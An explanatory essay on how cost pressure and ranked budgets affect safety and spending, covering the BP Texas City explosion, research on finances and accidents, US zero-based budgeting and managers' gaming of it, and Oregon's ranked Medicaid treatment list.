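On the morning of the explosion, operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The main gauge was faulty and covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. Shortly after one o'clock, the control screen showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet. A backup alarm did not sound, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to use.

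The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, and its weight forced open the relief valves below. The valves discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency releases with a stack open to the air. When the drum overflowed, liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. A flare system would have contained the liquid and burned off the vapour, but neither Amoco nor BP had connected one. The 15 people who died were contractors working in and around trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

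Managers knew before the restart that the gauge, the glass and a pressure valve were not working properly. The operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was watching three processing units by himself.

### A cut of 25 per cent

In 1999 BP's chief executive told its business units to cut cash costs by at least 25 per cent from the 1998 level by 2001. The head of refining and marketing said this was more a directive than a loose target. One refinery's leader thought the cut was unsafe after years of earlier reductions and refused to make it in full. Texas City's managers cut fixed costs by about 23 per cent in the first year.

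The U.S. Chemical Safety Board described the order as an "across-the-budget" cut. Executives who order such a cut don't have to say which work matters least, so managers below them decide what to stop paying for, and those managers usually have to keep the plant running. Suppose a refinery spends 60 on work needed for this month's output and 40 on training, inspection and replacing old equipment, and has to save 25. If managers can take only 5 from the first group without losing production, they have to take 20 from the second, which halves it. The work whose absence takes longest to notice is then cut first, although nobody chose that ranking.

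Texas City's accounts fit this pattern. Between 1998 and 1999, capital spending on safe operation and on legal requirements for health, safety and the environment fell by 33 million dollars, or 45 per cent, nearly twice the percentage cut in fixed costs. Safety spending clearly had no special protection, although the two figures come from different budgets and so do not prove that managers took money from one to spare the other. In 1999 the refinery also saved money on fire drills, safety committee meetings, inspection staff and the central training organisation.

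| What managers reduced or put off | Change | When the weakness would show |
|---|---|---|
| Training department | From 28 staff to 8 between 1998 and 2004 | When operators faced an unusual event, such as a restart |
| Control-board operators | Two positions merged into one in 1999 | When several units needed attention at once |
| Study of the unit's relief valves | Delayed by at least a year, and still unfinished in 2005 | When a release was larger than the drum could hold |
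| Connection to a flare | Rejected in 2002 | When liquid or vapour escaped from the stack |

None of these cuts would normally have stopped production the next day, but each made the others more dangerous. A tired operator working without a colleague needed good training more, and a mistake at the control board did more harm without a flare. Managers who judged each saving separately would have underestimated the combined risk. A ranking of safety measures fails for the same reason when the measures depend on one another.

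The flare decision shows how small a saving could be. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it large enough to serve the tower's unit too. A smaller line would save 150,000 dollars. The refinery manager kept to the original project and told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". A full connection would have cost more than 150,000 dollars, but the explosion led to financial losses of over 1.5 billion dollars. Removing even a 1 per cent chance of such a loss would have justified spending 15 million dollars on a connection.

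Amoco's safety standard, which BP adopted, required refineries to replace open stacks with flares or closed systems whenever they made major modifications. In 1997 Amoco instead replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment. BP managers later argued that a like-for-like replacement did not count as a modification, although the standard contained no such exemption. Legal requirements were no more effective. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, cited the refinery in 1992 over relief valves on another unit that discharged in an unsafe place, but withdrew the citation in a settlement two years later and never returned to check.

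### Warnings and a second cut

In 2002, a new director of BP's sites in the area concluded that the refinery's equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study reported more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and serious concern about a major accident. BP's head of refining asked how the site had got into such a state, and a second group of analysts blamed the fall in maintenance spending over the previous decade. They found that total maintenance spending fell by 41 per cent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco, and that staff accepted cuts without raising concerns. Yet in October 2002, as that analysis was being completed, the head of refining warned that refining was in financial "crisis mode" and said managers should curb spending.

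In 2004, a ruptured pipe caused a fire that did $30 million in damage, and three workers died in two other accidents. That November, managers showed supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work". In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported exceptionally high fear of a catastrophe. A safety plan dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

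BP's refining leadership had meanwhile asked for another 25 per cent cut, for 2005. The early budget applied it to capital spending, including money for safety and plant maintenance. Texas City's leader objected and recovered less than half of the cut. The reduction can't explain much of what went wrong in March, because most of the damage to equipment, staffing and training was older. But it does show that BP's executives sought further cuts after three deaths and a series of written warnings.

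The refinery wasn't short of money by then. It had made more than a billion dollars in 2004, the most of any BP refinery. The second cut looks more like a response to pressure to match competitors' returns. Solomon Associates, which compares refineries' performance, had found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar plants, and the refinery's managers set a goal of closing the 25 per cent gap. On the same firm's figures, the refinery's equipment was among the least reliable in the country, ranking 79th out of 82. Maintenance spending had risen by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. As in Repenning and Sterman's account of deferred maintenance, spending too little earlier had raised the plant's later costs, and a benchmark based on cost alone made the extra spending look like waste.

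BP disputed the claim that budget cuts had harmed safety at Texas City. EHS Today's *CSB* reported that BP spokesman Neil Chapman pointed to the company's own investigation, which had not identified funding and budget decisions as root causes. BP also said it disagreed with parts of the final report but did not elaborate (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

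BP's position is hard to reconcile with its own 2002 analysis, which linked the refinery's poor condition to reduced maintenance. The position is more defensible if BP meant that money does not explain everything. Contractors' trailers stood near the drum mainly for convenience, and moving them would have cost little. Operators also departed from the written start-up procedure. The cuts made an overflow more likely and its consequences worse, but nobody can tell from one accident whether it would have happened without them.

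### Why the injury figures looked good

In July 2004, Texas City's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that the site had its best-ever injury rate. This standard measure counts injuries and illnesses serious enough to record per 100 full-time workers in a year. Most are falls, cuts, burns and strains, which companies can reduce with better gloves, ladders and driving habits. Those improvements don't stop pipes from corroding. Preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases is a separate discipline, which the industry calls process safety.

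Explosions are also so rare that the injury rate doesn't reflect the risk of one until it happens. Suppose neglect raises the yearly chance of an explosion tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The plant still has about a 95 per cent chance of going the next five years without one. If it runs a successful campaign against minor injuries in those years, its safety record will usually improve even though an explosion has become more likely.

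BP's bonus plan at the refinery encouraged managers to focus on the wrong figure, the injury rate. Cost targets determined 50 per cent of the bonus and safety 10 per cent, and in 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure in the plan. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Texas City had also tracked the share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time, which fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The manager responsible said the decline followed the removal of that measure from the bonus formula. Over the same period, leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 a year to 607. BP executives considered stepping in but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

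Baker's panel reached the same conclusion about all five refineries. It wrote that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" better injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*). In its opening statement, the panel warned that time without an accident can breed complacency, until "people can forget to be afraid" (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). At Texas City, though, many workers were afraid. Senior managers learned of this fear through surveys and presentations, but the workers had no power to stop a budget cut.

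OSHA overlooked similar risks because it chose many of its inspections by injury rate. Before the explosion, it had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. Its inspectors also visited after accidents and complaints, and over 20 years they collected $77,860 in penalties. After the explosion, OSHA found more than 300 serious and deliberate violations and fined BP $21 million.

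### Drift towards the limit

Eight years before the explosion, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation for this kind of decline. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation loses too much money to survive; beyond the second, its staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, its operations are no longer safe.

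Managers demand efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Both tend to bring the work closer to the limit of safety. People notice the financial and workload limits every day, in budgets and in tiredness, but they may not see the safety limit until they cross it. Backup systems make it harder to see. If a plant has three safeguards and one fails, nothing happens, and the staff may conclude that they did not need it.

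Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises Rasmussen as treating "human error" largely as a product of comparing accidents with the rulebook. On this view, investigators who do this will always find errors, because people never follow rules to the letter. The behaviour of Texas City's operators supports this view. They had learned from experience that filling the tower beyond the range of its gauge did no harm. In the five years before the explosion, they did so in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half the level stayed out of range for over an hour.

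Rasmussen proposed making the limit visible to the people who work near it and helping them learn to handle it. BP had installed software for much the same purpose. It compared each unit's readings with set limits and could report deviations to managers, but nobody had switched on the reporting feature or set an upper limit for the level in the tower.

The model explains the direction of drift better than its speed. It gives no way to measure how far a plant is from the limit, so a finance director can't use it to tell a harmless saving from a dangerous one. Drift also isn't inevitable, as the refinery leader showed by resisting the 1999 target. The model is hard to prove wrong because almost any accident can be described as drift in hindsight. To find out whether tight money usually leads to accidents, researchers have to compare many companies, including those without accidents.

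### Airlines and their profits

Airlines suit such a comparison because governments record their accidents and large carriers publish financial accounts. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She found that less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and of less serious incidents, and that the relationship was stronger for smaller carriers. This fits the idea that less profitable airlines spend less on maintenance, training or experienced crews.

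The correlation also has other possible explanations. A crash can frighten passengers away, so accidents may cause low profits. Bad managers may cause both losses and accidents, in which case extra money would not make their airline much safer. A small carrier may fly older aircraft into more difficult airports. Researchers can allow for differences they measure, such as routes, but the quality of management is hard to measure. A regulator therefore can't work out from a correlation how many accidents a subsidy would prevent, nor can a board work out what a 25 per cent cut would do.

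Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to the university, airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 per cent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7 per cent less likely.

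This partly contradicts Rose, since it implies that very bad years are relatively safe. The two researchers studied different periods and used different measures. Rose looked at how much money an airline made, and Madsen looked at how close it came to its target. When an airline is close to its target, a small saving can determine whether it meets it. An airline far below its target can't close the gap by postponing a few repairs, and it may fear that an accident would put it out of business. Madsen doubted that managers consciously decide to cut safety to reach a target. Many small decisions could have the same effect without any of them looking like a safety cut.

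### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel, 2017) found something similar outside aviation. The paper combined OSHA's injury records for individual workplaces with the results of the listed companies that owned them. Injury rates were about an eighth higher at companies that exactly met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. About one worker in 24 was hurt or fell ill in a year at the first group of companies, compared with one in 27 at the others.

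The companies that barely met their earnings targets had also increased employees' workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Both could explain how pressure to meet a target leads to injuries, and both match what executives told Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal about sacrificing long-term value to meet short-term goals. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker relationship where unions were stronger, where workers' compensation premiums depended more on a company's claims, and where companies did more business with the government, all conditions in which someone outside management could penalize the company for injuries.

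*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016), found in American data that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after a fall in its cash flow, and fell when it received extra cash. To test whether money itself affected injuries, Cohn and Wardlaw looked for changes in cash that were unrelated to safety, such as those caused by a 2004 law that temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits companies brought home. Congress did not pass it because of any company's injury record, so a fall in injuries among the companies that benefited is better evidence of cause than a simple correlation. Companies with large foreign profits may still have been changing in other ways that affected injuries.

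More recent work suggests that financial targets can affect safety more than debt does. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, followed American companies after private investment firms bought them. Injury rates fell substantially and stayed lower at companies that had been listed on a stock exchange, but not at companies that had already been private. This happened even though such buyers usually load a company with debt, which should have made injuries more common. One likely reason for the fall is that the listed companies no longer had to satisfy the stock market every quarter.

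All three studies measure injury rates, which can miss the risk of a major accident. At Texas City, injury rates were the one measure that improved while the risk of an explosion grew, so a study that included the refinery's 2004 figures would have counted it as a plant where cost pressure did no harm. Companies under pressure may also discourage workers from reporting injuries, which would hide part of any effect. The studies still give good reason to believe that financial pressure leads to more small accidents that injure workers. Airline crashes are more like refinery explosions, but the evidence that financial pressure causes them is weaker.

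### Nuclear plants after they were sold

The clearest contrary result comes from nuclear power. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, mostly from the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Critics feared that owners whose income depended on market prices would spend less on safety. Catherine Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* and found that safety did not decline and, on some measures, improved.

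She compared the change at reactors that utilities sold with the change at reactors they kept. Suppose unplanned shutdowns fell from 10 to 7 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others. The sold reactors would probably have had 2 fewer shutdowns even without the sale, as the others did, so the sale accounts for a fall of 1. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between the two groups, such as older equipment, and of trends that affect both. It would mislead if the sold reactors had already been improving faster.

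Her indicators of safety included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. These are more closely related to serious accidents than ordinary injuries are, but no reactor in the sample melted down, so she couldn't measure the worst risk directly. The sales changed the owners' incentives to spend but didn't necessarily leave them short of money. Her result is therefore evidence against the claim that the profit motive always reduces safety, but weaker evidence about what a bankrupt owner would do.

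### Why money hurts safety in some places and not others

Part of the answer may be who pays when a plant stops. Under the old rules, a utility could often pass its costs on to customers. An independent owner sells power at the market price and loses that income whenever the reactor shuts down. At 40 dollars per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about 960,000 dollars a day. The owner therefore has a commercial reason to replace a worn pump before it fails, and the same maintenance often makes the reactor safer.

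But BP also lost money from breakdowns at Texas City. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager calculated that it had had $136 million in process safety losses so far that year, over 90 per cent of the total for BP's refineries. A costly outage motivates managers only if they connect it with the spending that would have prevented it. Texas City's managers changed often, and the consultants who surveyed the refinery noted that the results of neglected maintenance might appear "on someone else's watch".

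How quickly a near miss costs the owner money matters for the same reason. When a reactor's protection system detects a dangerous condition, it shuts the reactor down, and the owner loses money that day. At Texas City, operators could overfill the tower during repeated start-ups and still deliver gasoline on time, because no automatic device stopped the flow when the level got too high. Such a device would have made start-ups less convenient, but the problem would have been much harder to ignore.

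Nuclear plants are also inspected far more closely than the refinery was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every American nuclear plant, where they can notice postponed work long before it causes an accident, and it can order a reactor to shut down. The refinery went seven years without a planned process safety inspection. None of the studies separates the effect of inspectors from that of outage costs, since nuclear plants have both. But Caskey and Ozel's findings on unions and insurance also suggest that outside pressure limits the damage.

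American law did not require BP to consider how its budget cuts would affect safety. Federal rules required refineries to review changes to equipment, chemicals and procedures in advance, but not changes to budgets or staffing. BP's policy at Texas City did call for reviews of staffing changes. One such review recommended a second control-board operator for start-ups, but managers did not fully carry out the recommendation. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) announced its findings, it urged OSHA to make companies assess how budget cuts, mergers and staff reductions would affect safety. Such a review would have required someone at Texas City to write down what the refinery would stop doing to save 25 per cent.

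## Ranked budgets in the US government and how managers gamed them

In the late 1970s, under a method called zero-based budgeting, federal managers in the United States had to write down every year what they would stop doing if they had less money. They had to justify existing spending as well as new spending, whereas officials using ordinary, or incremental, budgeting take last year's budget as given and argue about the changes.

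### From packages to a single list

*Streamlining Zero-base Budgeting Will Benefit Decisionmaking* (1979), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office), describes the procedure. An agency first divides its work into units, such as an alcoholism programme or pamphlet printing. The manager of each unit prepares "decision packages" that state the aims of the work, what would happen without it, other ways of doing it, and its cost at several levels of effort. According to Fortune (2015), federal managers had to give four funding levels, from the minimum needed to keep a programme viable to an amount that would cover extra services.

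The manager ranks the packages and sends the list to a superior, who merges it with lists from other units and passes the combined list up. Senior officials then have one list and can decide how far down it to fund.

Because managers rank levels of spending and not whole programmes, officials can shrink a programme without closing it. Suppose an agency's inspection and research offices each spend 100 a year. Each submits a minimum package of 80, a package of 20 that restores current spending, and a package of 10 for new work. The head of the agency merges them like this:

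| Rank | Package | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspections, minimum | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | Research, minimum | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | Inspections, back to current level | 20 | 180 |
| 4 | Inspections, new work | 10 | 190 |
| 5 | Research, back to current level | 20 | 210 |
| 6 | Research, new work | 10 | 220 |

If the agency's budget falls from 200 to 190, it can fund only the first four packages. Funding for inspections rises to 110, and funding for research falls to 80. An across-the-board cut would have taken 5 from each office.

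### From the Department of Agriculture to the White House

In the spring of 1962, the Department of Agriculture tried to review all its programmes at once, from the ground up, to find any that had survived through inertia. *Comprehensive versus incremental budgeting in the Department of Agriculture* (Wildavsky and Hammond, 1965) examined how far the trial achieved its aims, as part of a wider debate over whether officials should reconsider the whole budget or only adjust last year's figures. According to GAO, the trial got a reputation as a failure and the department abandoned the method.

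Private business revived zero-based budgeting. According to D Magazine, Peter Pyhrr introduced a version at Texas Instruments, an electronics company, in 1969, and Jimmy Carter, then governor of Georgia, hired him to bring it to the state government. During his 1976 presidential campaign, Carter promised to bring it to the federal government too. He took office in 1977, and federal agencies first used the method to prepare their budgets for the 1979 fiscal year.

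### How far the rankings changed spending

*An Evaluation of the Initial Year of Zero-Base Budgeting* covered ten departments and six agencies with 74 per cent of the federal government's budget authority. It found no significant savings in the 1979 budgets, although saving money had not been the purpose. Agencies moved some money to activities they ranked higher. These findings rest on what agencies told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and had issued the instructions for zero-base budgeting. The agencies therefore had some reason to describe the results favourably, though most complained that the work took too much time.

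GAO was less impressed, concluding that zero-based budgeting had changed the federal budget process very little. Its staff held 163 in-depth interviews in companies, federal agencies, states and one county, and surveyed another 60 budget officers by telephone. In all types of organisation, cuts more often came from outside pressure, such as a tax revolt or a fall in the market, and managers did not always use their rankings to decide what to cut.

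Existing law limited what a ranking could do in the federal government. About 76 per cent of the president's proposed budget for 1980 was for "relatively uncontrollable" items such as social security and interest on the national debt. The government would still owe these payments even if an official ranked them last. GAO answered that Congress could change the underlying laws over several years, but this did not help managers who had to make cuts by October.

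The rankings were in effect internal policies, and they did not bind officials at the next level either. Agency officials expected OMB to accept their priorities and were frustrated when it didn't, but no rule required OMB to do so. OMB replied that it had to weigh each programme against every other federal programme and the state of the economy. Congress then made its own decisions through several committees, which organised their information differently. GAO's *Can Zero-Base Budgeting Be Successfully Applied to the Federal Budget Process?* (1979), an article by the office's controller, identified the lack of a single high-level decision-maker as a serious difficulty.

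The best example of a ranking that held up in a real shortage comes from San Mateo County, California. In 1978 the county expected to lose revenue if voters approved Proposition 13, which limited property taxes. Before the vote, its managers prepared one budget for each outcome. Departments described a minimum level at 80 per cent of their current funding and added steps of 4 per cent, a size the county had chosen after testing others. The measure passed, and the supervisors adopted the smaller budget. When state aid later arrived, they used the same method to decide what to restore.

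The county's final budget was 83 per cent of the previous year's, and GAO reported that the cuts fell on lower-priority work. However, the size of the cut limited the choices. If every department kept its 80 per cent minimum, the county could afford only 3 of the 20 percentage points above it. San Mateo is a single case, but its managers ranked the work before they knew the budget and largely kept to the ranking afterwards. Unlike federal managers, they also had one board of supervisors to make the final decision.

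### Hiding and shuffling the packages

Most accounts of gaming come from officials' interviews, testimony and remarks to reporters. No evaluator appears to have counted how often managers gamed the rankings. The volume of paperwork gave them an opportunity. One federal agency produced 4,478 packages for 751 units, and its budget submission grew from about 22,500 pages to more than 90,000. An official who spent five minutes on each package would have needed 373 hours, or more than nine working weeks. Officials at another agency told GAO that they often threw the information away because they had no time to review it.

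One trick was to rank something last because superiors would have to fund it anyway. Suppose a manager has a budget of 50 and three packages: legally required inspections at 30, staff training at 20, and new offices at 10. An honest ranking puts the inspections first and training second, which leaves nothing for the offices. If the manager puts training first, the offices second and the inspections last, only 20 is left for the inspections. Superiors can't allow that, so unless they change the order, they have to raise the budget to 60, and the manager gets the new offices.

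The evidence that federal managers gamed the rankings is an anecdote. *'Washington Monument Syndrome'* (Sully, 2015) cites a 1977 Washington Post article that described lower-level officials giving their lowest priorities to items they knew were safe from cuts. The reporter quoted an unnamed senior budget official, who was well placed to see the rankings but had no obvious need to prove the claim.

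The manager in this example knows which package he would really give up, but his superiors can't easily tell whether the training or the offices matter more to him, though they may recognise that the inspections are compulsory. Many organisations that GAO studied exempted a base of necessary activities from review. This stops managers from using compulsory work to bargain for other funding, but it also gives them a reason to have weaker projects classified as necessary. OMB was reportedly taking steps against the trick in 1977, but Sully could not find out what they were.

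GAO found that some managers in government and business also hid unnecessary activities among the essential ones in their highest-ranked packages, and that some ranked their own pet projects high and other people's low. This evidence is stronger than a remark to a newspaper because it comes from systematic interviews, but GAO didn't say how many managers did this or name any of them. Doctors who work under a ranked list of treatments can game it in a similar way through their choice of diagnosis.

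A manager who bundles essential and nonessential spending knows what the essential part would cost alone. If an inspection package includes 30 staff, a superior needs an independent measure of the workload to find out that 24 could do the inspections. GAO's *OMB Needs To Intensify Its Work Measurement Effort* (1978) examined five agencies that OMB considered to have the best zero-based budget submissions. Even among these, three had not used work measurement to calculate their staffing needs.

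If reviewers at Texas Instruments found something unnecessary in a manager's top packages, they penalized the manager by moving that manager's funding line down "a bit". Whether this deters anyone depends on how often reviewers find the hidden work. Suppose a manager hides 5 units of spending and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, in which case he loses the 5 units and pays a penalty. He expects to gain from hiding the spending unless the penalty is at least 15 units, three times the amount hidden. A small penalty would work only with much more frequent checks. The company also rewarded managers who found a way to do their work with half the budget, which gave them some reason to reveal what they knew.

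Managers could also exploit the minimum level. A manager who says his unit needs at least 95 per cent of its current budget puts only the last 5 per cent at risk, and his superiors usually don't know how little the unit could run on, as he does. *An Evaluation of the Initial Year of Zero-Base Budgeting* found that most federal agencies set the minimum at an arbitrary percentage below existing spending instead of working out what their units needed. This finding is the firmest evidence about any of these practices because it covers most of the federal budget. However, agencies did this to make their units' figures uniform, so it does not prove they were trying to protect their budgets.

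A fixed percentage can counter gaming by preventing managers from choosing a comfortable minimum, as San Mateo's 80 per cent did. But it also hides differences between units. A control room that needs ten operators to cover every shift can't run safely on eight, while an office next door might manage on half its staff. If both report a minimum of 80 per cent, officials can't tell which can bear a cut. GAO suggested rewarding managers for sharing what they knew by returning part of the money from any accepted cut to their programmes, for activities that Congress had approved.

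### Closing the monument first

An agency can also respond to a cut by closing its most visible service, hoping that public anger will get the money back. Americans call this the Washington Monument tactic. The name comes from events that began in December 1968, when the National Park Service lost 4 per cent of its budget. Its director, George Hartzog, closed about 200 parks and monuments on Mondays and Tuesdays, including the Grand Canyon and the Washington Monument. After a public outcry, he had 17 million dollars back by the end of March 1969, as Sully recounts.

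The closures and the restored money are well documented, but Hartzog's motive is less certain. He wrote in his autobiography that he had decided to "spread the pain" and do as little harm as possible at any one place. Popik, in *Washington Monument Syndrome (Washington Monument Strategy)*, also doubts that he meant to provoke complaints to Congress. But Hartzog described budgeting as a game of cat and mouse between the president and Congress, and Sully thinks he was trying to take part. Closing two days a week was a less extreme response to a 4 per cent cut than it looks, because a closed park still needs guards and repairs, so each closure would have saved less than a full day's costs.

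Hartzog used the tactic eight years before federal agencies adopted zero-based budgeting, so his case is not an example of gaming a ranked list. James Lynn, who ran OMB under President Ford, linked the tactic to ranked budgets in 1976. He drew laughter when he told a Senate subcommittee that whenever someone asked the Interior Department, which includes the Park Service, to spend less, it offered to shorten the monument's opening hours. Lynn gave no dates or names, and as head of the budget office he had an interest in making agencies' objections look insincere.

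The agency has an advantage because it knows what else it could have cut. Visitors who find a gate locked can't see the vacant office that the agency kept. Lynn's remedy was a separate review unit, often in the same department, to distinguish the monuments from the "real soft spots". Such a unit knows more about the work than OMB or Congress does, though its staff may hesitate to expose colleagues. Lynn said departments already used such units, but it is unclear whether they usually worked.

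An agency that wants its funding restored cuts what the public will miss immediately. Texas City's managers had the opposite incentive and made cuts that nobody outside the refinery would notice. Neither choice depends on which cut would do the least harm. A safety department could use the monument tactic by offering to close its emergency line first, or it could avoid a dispute by postponing inspections.

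### The case for the method

Zero-base budgeting created a lot of paperwork, but it made managers describe the effects of a cut before anyone made it. In each package, they set out what would happen if the work wasn't done and what results to expect at different levels of funding. Under incremental budgeting, a superior might learn only that a unit wanted 3 per cent more than last year. In *An Evaluation of the Initial Year of Zero-Base Budgeting*, agencies rated ranking priorities as the most useful part of the method, ahead of wider participation by managers and comparisons between programmes. GAO found that it improved communication and made people more aware of their organisations' priorities. Legislators in Idaho and Colorado used the material directly.

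The descriptions were only as good as the information behind them. An official in one state's police department told GAO that it counted accidents and traffic violations in each patrol area but did not adjust for population or traffic. An area with 200 accidents might be safer than one with 100 if it had four times as many cars, so the raw counts could mislead anyone ranking patrols. Agencies also had trouble ranking activities that depended on one another or had no measurable output, and accident prevention often has both problems.

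To reduce paperwork but keep the analysis, GAO proposed that agencies study a limited number of programmes in depth each year and collect only enough information about the rest to rank them. OMB refused in 1979, insisting on packages for every programme. The following year, in *Budget Formulation*, GAO urged OMB to make sure agencies kept analysing priorities and funding alternatives as they simplified the process. By September 1981, under President Reagan, OMB had dropped the zero-based requirements altogether, according to GAO's *Progress in Improving Program and Budget Information for Congressional Use*.

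Georgia brought zero-base budgeting back in 2012 after about three decades, according to *Zero‐Base Budgeting Redux in Georgia* (Lauth, 2014). The new version is close to what GAO had proposed. Each year the Georgia Office of Planning and Budget consults the legislature's budget offices and selects some programmes for review. The number must not exceed what the available staff can prepare and analyse.

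## Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments

Federal agencies ranked their work internally, and officials at each higher level could change the order. In 1989 Oregon's legislature chose a stricter method for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes that each state runs with federal help. It told an independent commission to rank medical treatments in public and gave up its right to change the order. Legislators would decide only how much to spend, which would determine how far down the list the state covered treatments.

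### Cutting treatments before people

The law grew out of a dispute over transplants. In 1987 the legislature decided not to fund them, and the state refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia. He died while supporters were still raising the money. When a state representative tried to restore the funding, John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate, opposed the bill. He argued that it made little sense to pay for transplants for a few patients while many Oregonians had no insurance. He thought the state could afford to insure everyone if it refused to cover some treatments.

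Kitzhaber's 1989 law extended Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line. Until then, according to Heatherington's *History of the Prioritized List*, Oregon had dropped groups of people from the programme when it had to cut spending. The new policy was to drop treatments instead. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, add that the state promised not to save money by paying doctors and hospitals less than the cost of care. Both men worked for the programme, so they knew it well but had an interest in its reputation.

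The Health Services Commission had 11 members: five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker, and four people representing patients and those who pay for care. Their job was to rank services "from the most important to the least important", a phrase Kitzhaber quotes in *The Oregon Health Plan*. An independent actuary then calculated the cost of each item, and legislators funded services in ranked order until the money ran out.

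Because legislators could not reorder the list, it was expensive for them to favour a single treatment. If the funding line stood at 587 and a legislator wanted to fund the treatment ranked 600th, the state would also have to pay for the 12 treatments in between. Anyone who wanted a particular treatment funded had a better chance of persuading the commission to move it up the list.

### The formula of 1990

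The commission ranked pairs, each made up of a condition and a treatment for it. Few of these had good outcome studies, so it asked hundreds of specialists to estimate what would happen to patients with and without treatment. It then calculated a cost for each unit of benefit. In simplified notation:

cost per unit of benefit = C ÷ (Y × (Q₁ − Q₀))

C is the extra cost of the treatment, and Y is the number of years its benefit lasts. Q₁ and Q₀ are the patient's average quality of life with and without the treatment, weighted by the chance of each outcome, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). The commission put the treatments with the lowest cost per unit of benefit at the top.

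Suppose a dental device costs $100 and raises quality of life by 0.02 for ten years. It provides 0.2 units of benefit, at $500 per unit. A treatment for a deadly lung disease costs $20,000 and gives patients who would otherwise die 20 years at a quality of life of 0.5. It provides 10 units, at $2,000 per unit. The dental device ranks higher because it costs less per unit, although the lung treatment does 50 times as much good for each patient.

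The real list had the same fault. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) reported that treatment for thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked far above treatment for cystic fibrosis, that care for AIDS patients was at the very bottom, and that childhood immunisations were missing. The missing immunisations look like a clerical error that staff could easily correct, but the formula was working as designed when it ranked thumb-sucking high, because the resulting dental problems were cheap to treat.

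Every member of the commission, including those who weren't doctors, found the ranking unacceptable. DiPrete and Coffman concluded that a formula of this kind can measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. That is slightly too strong, since the formula counts improvement, and a more serious condition usually leaves more room for it. But a low enough price can outweigh any difference in seriousness.

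The formula favors the dental device because $20,000 buys 200 of them, which provide 40 units of benefit, compared with 10 from the lung treatment. That ranking is right if small benefits to many people can add up to more than one person's life, but most people don't accept that. The ranking was also sensitive to small errors. If the device really improved quality of life by only 0.005, its cost per unit would be $2,000, the same as the lung treatment's.

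### Categories and judgement

The commission gave up the formula, sorted treatments into 17 categories, and ranked the categories. Treatments that save people from an acute fatal condition and restore them to full health came first, maternity care second, preventive care for children fourth, and infertility services fifteenth. The last category was for treatments that do little or nothing for a patient's quality of life. The commission then ranked the treatments within each category by effectiveness and cost. Finally, its members moved individual items "by hand" where they thought the result was still wrong.

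The commissioners finished the new list in 1991. It ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature proposed to pay for the first 587. The list was easier to defend to a patient but harder to audit, because it relied on the commissioners' judgement and could not be recalculated from data as the 1990 ranking could.

In 2006 the commission ranked all the treatments again and went back to using some arithmetic. It gave each of nine new categories a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for "inconsequential care". Commissioners scored each treatment for its effects on health, suffering, other people and vulnerable groups, and in some categories for preventing complications. They multiplied the total by the category weight, the treatment's effectiveness and the share of patients who would need it. They now used cost only to break ties.

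A treatment's score depended heavily on the weight given to its category. A treatment for a chronic disease, in a category weighted 75, might have impact scores totalling 11 and an effectiveness of 4 out of 5. If every patient needs it, it scores 75 × 11 × 4 = 3,300. A cure for a non-fatal condition, in a category weighted 20, scores only 20 × 30 × 5 = 3,000 even with the highest mark on every measure.

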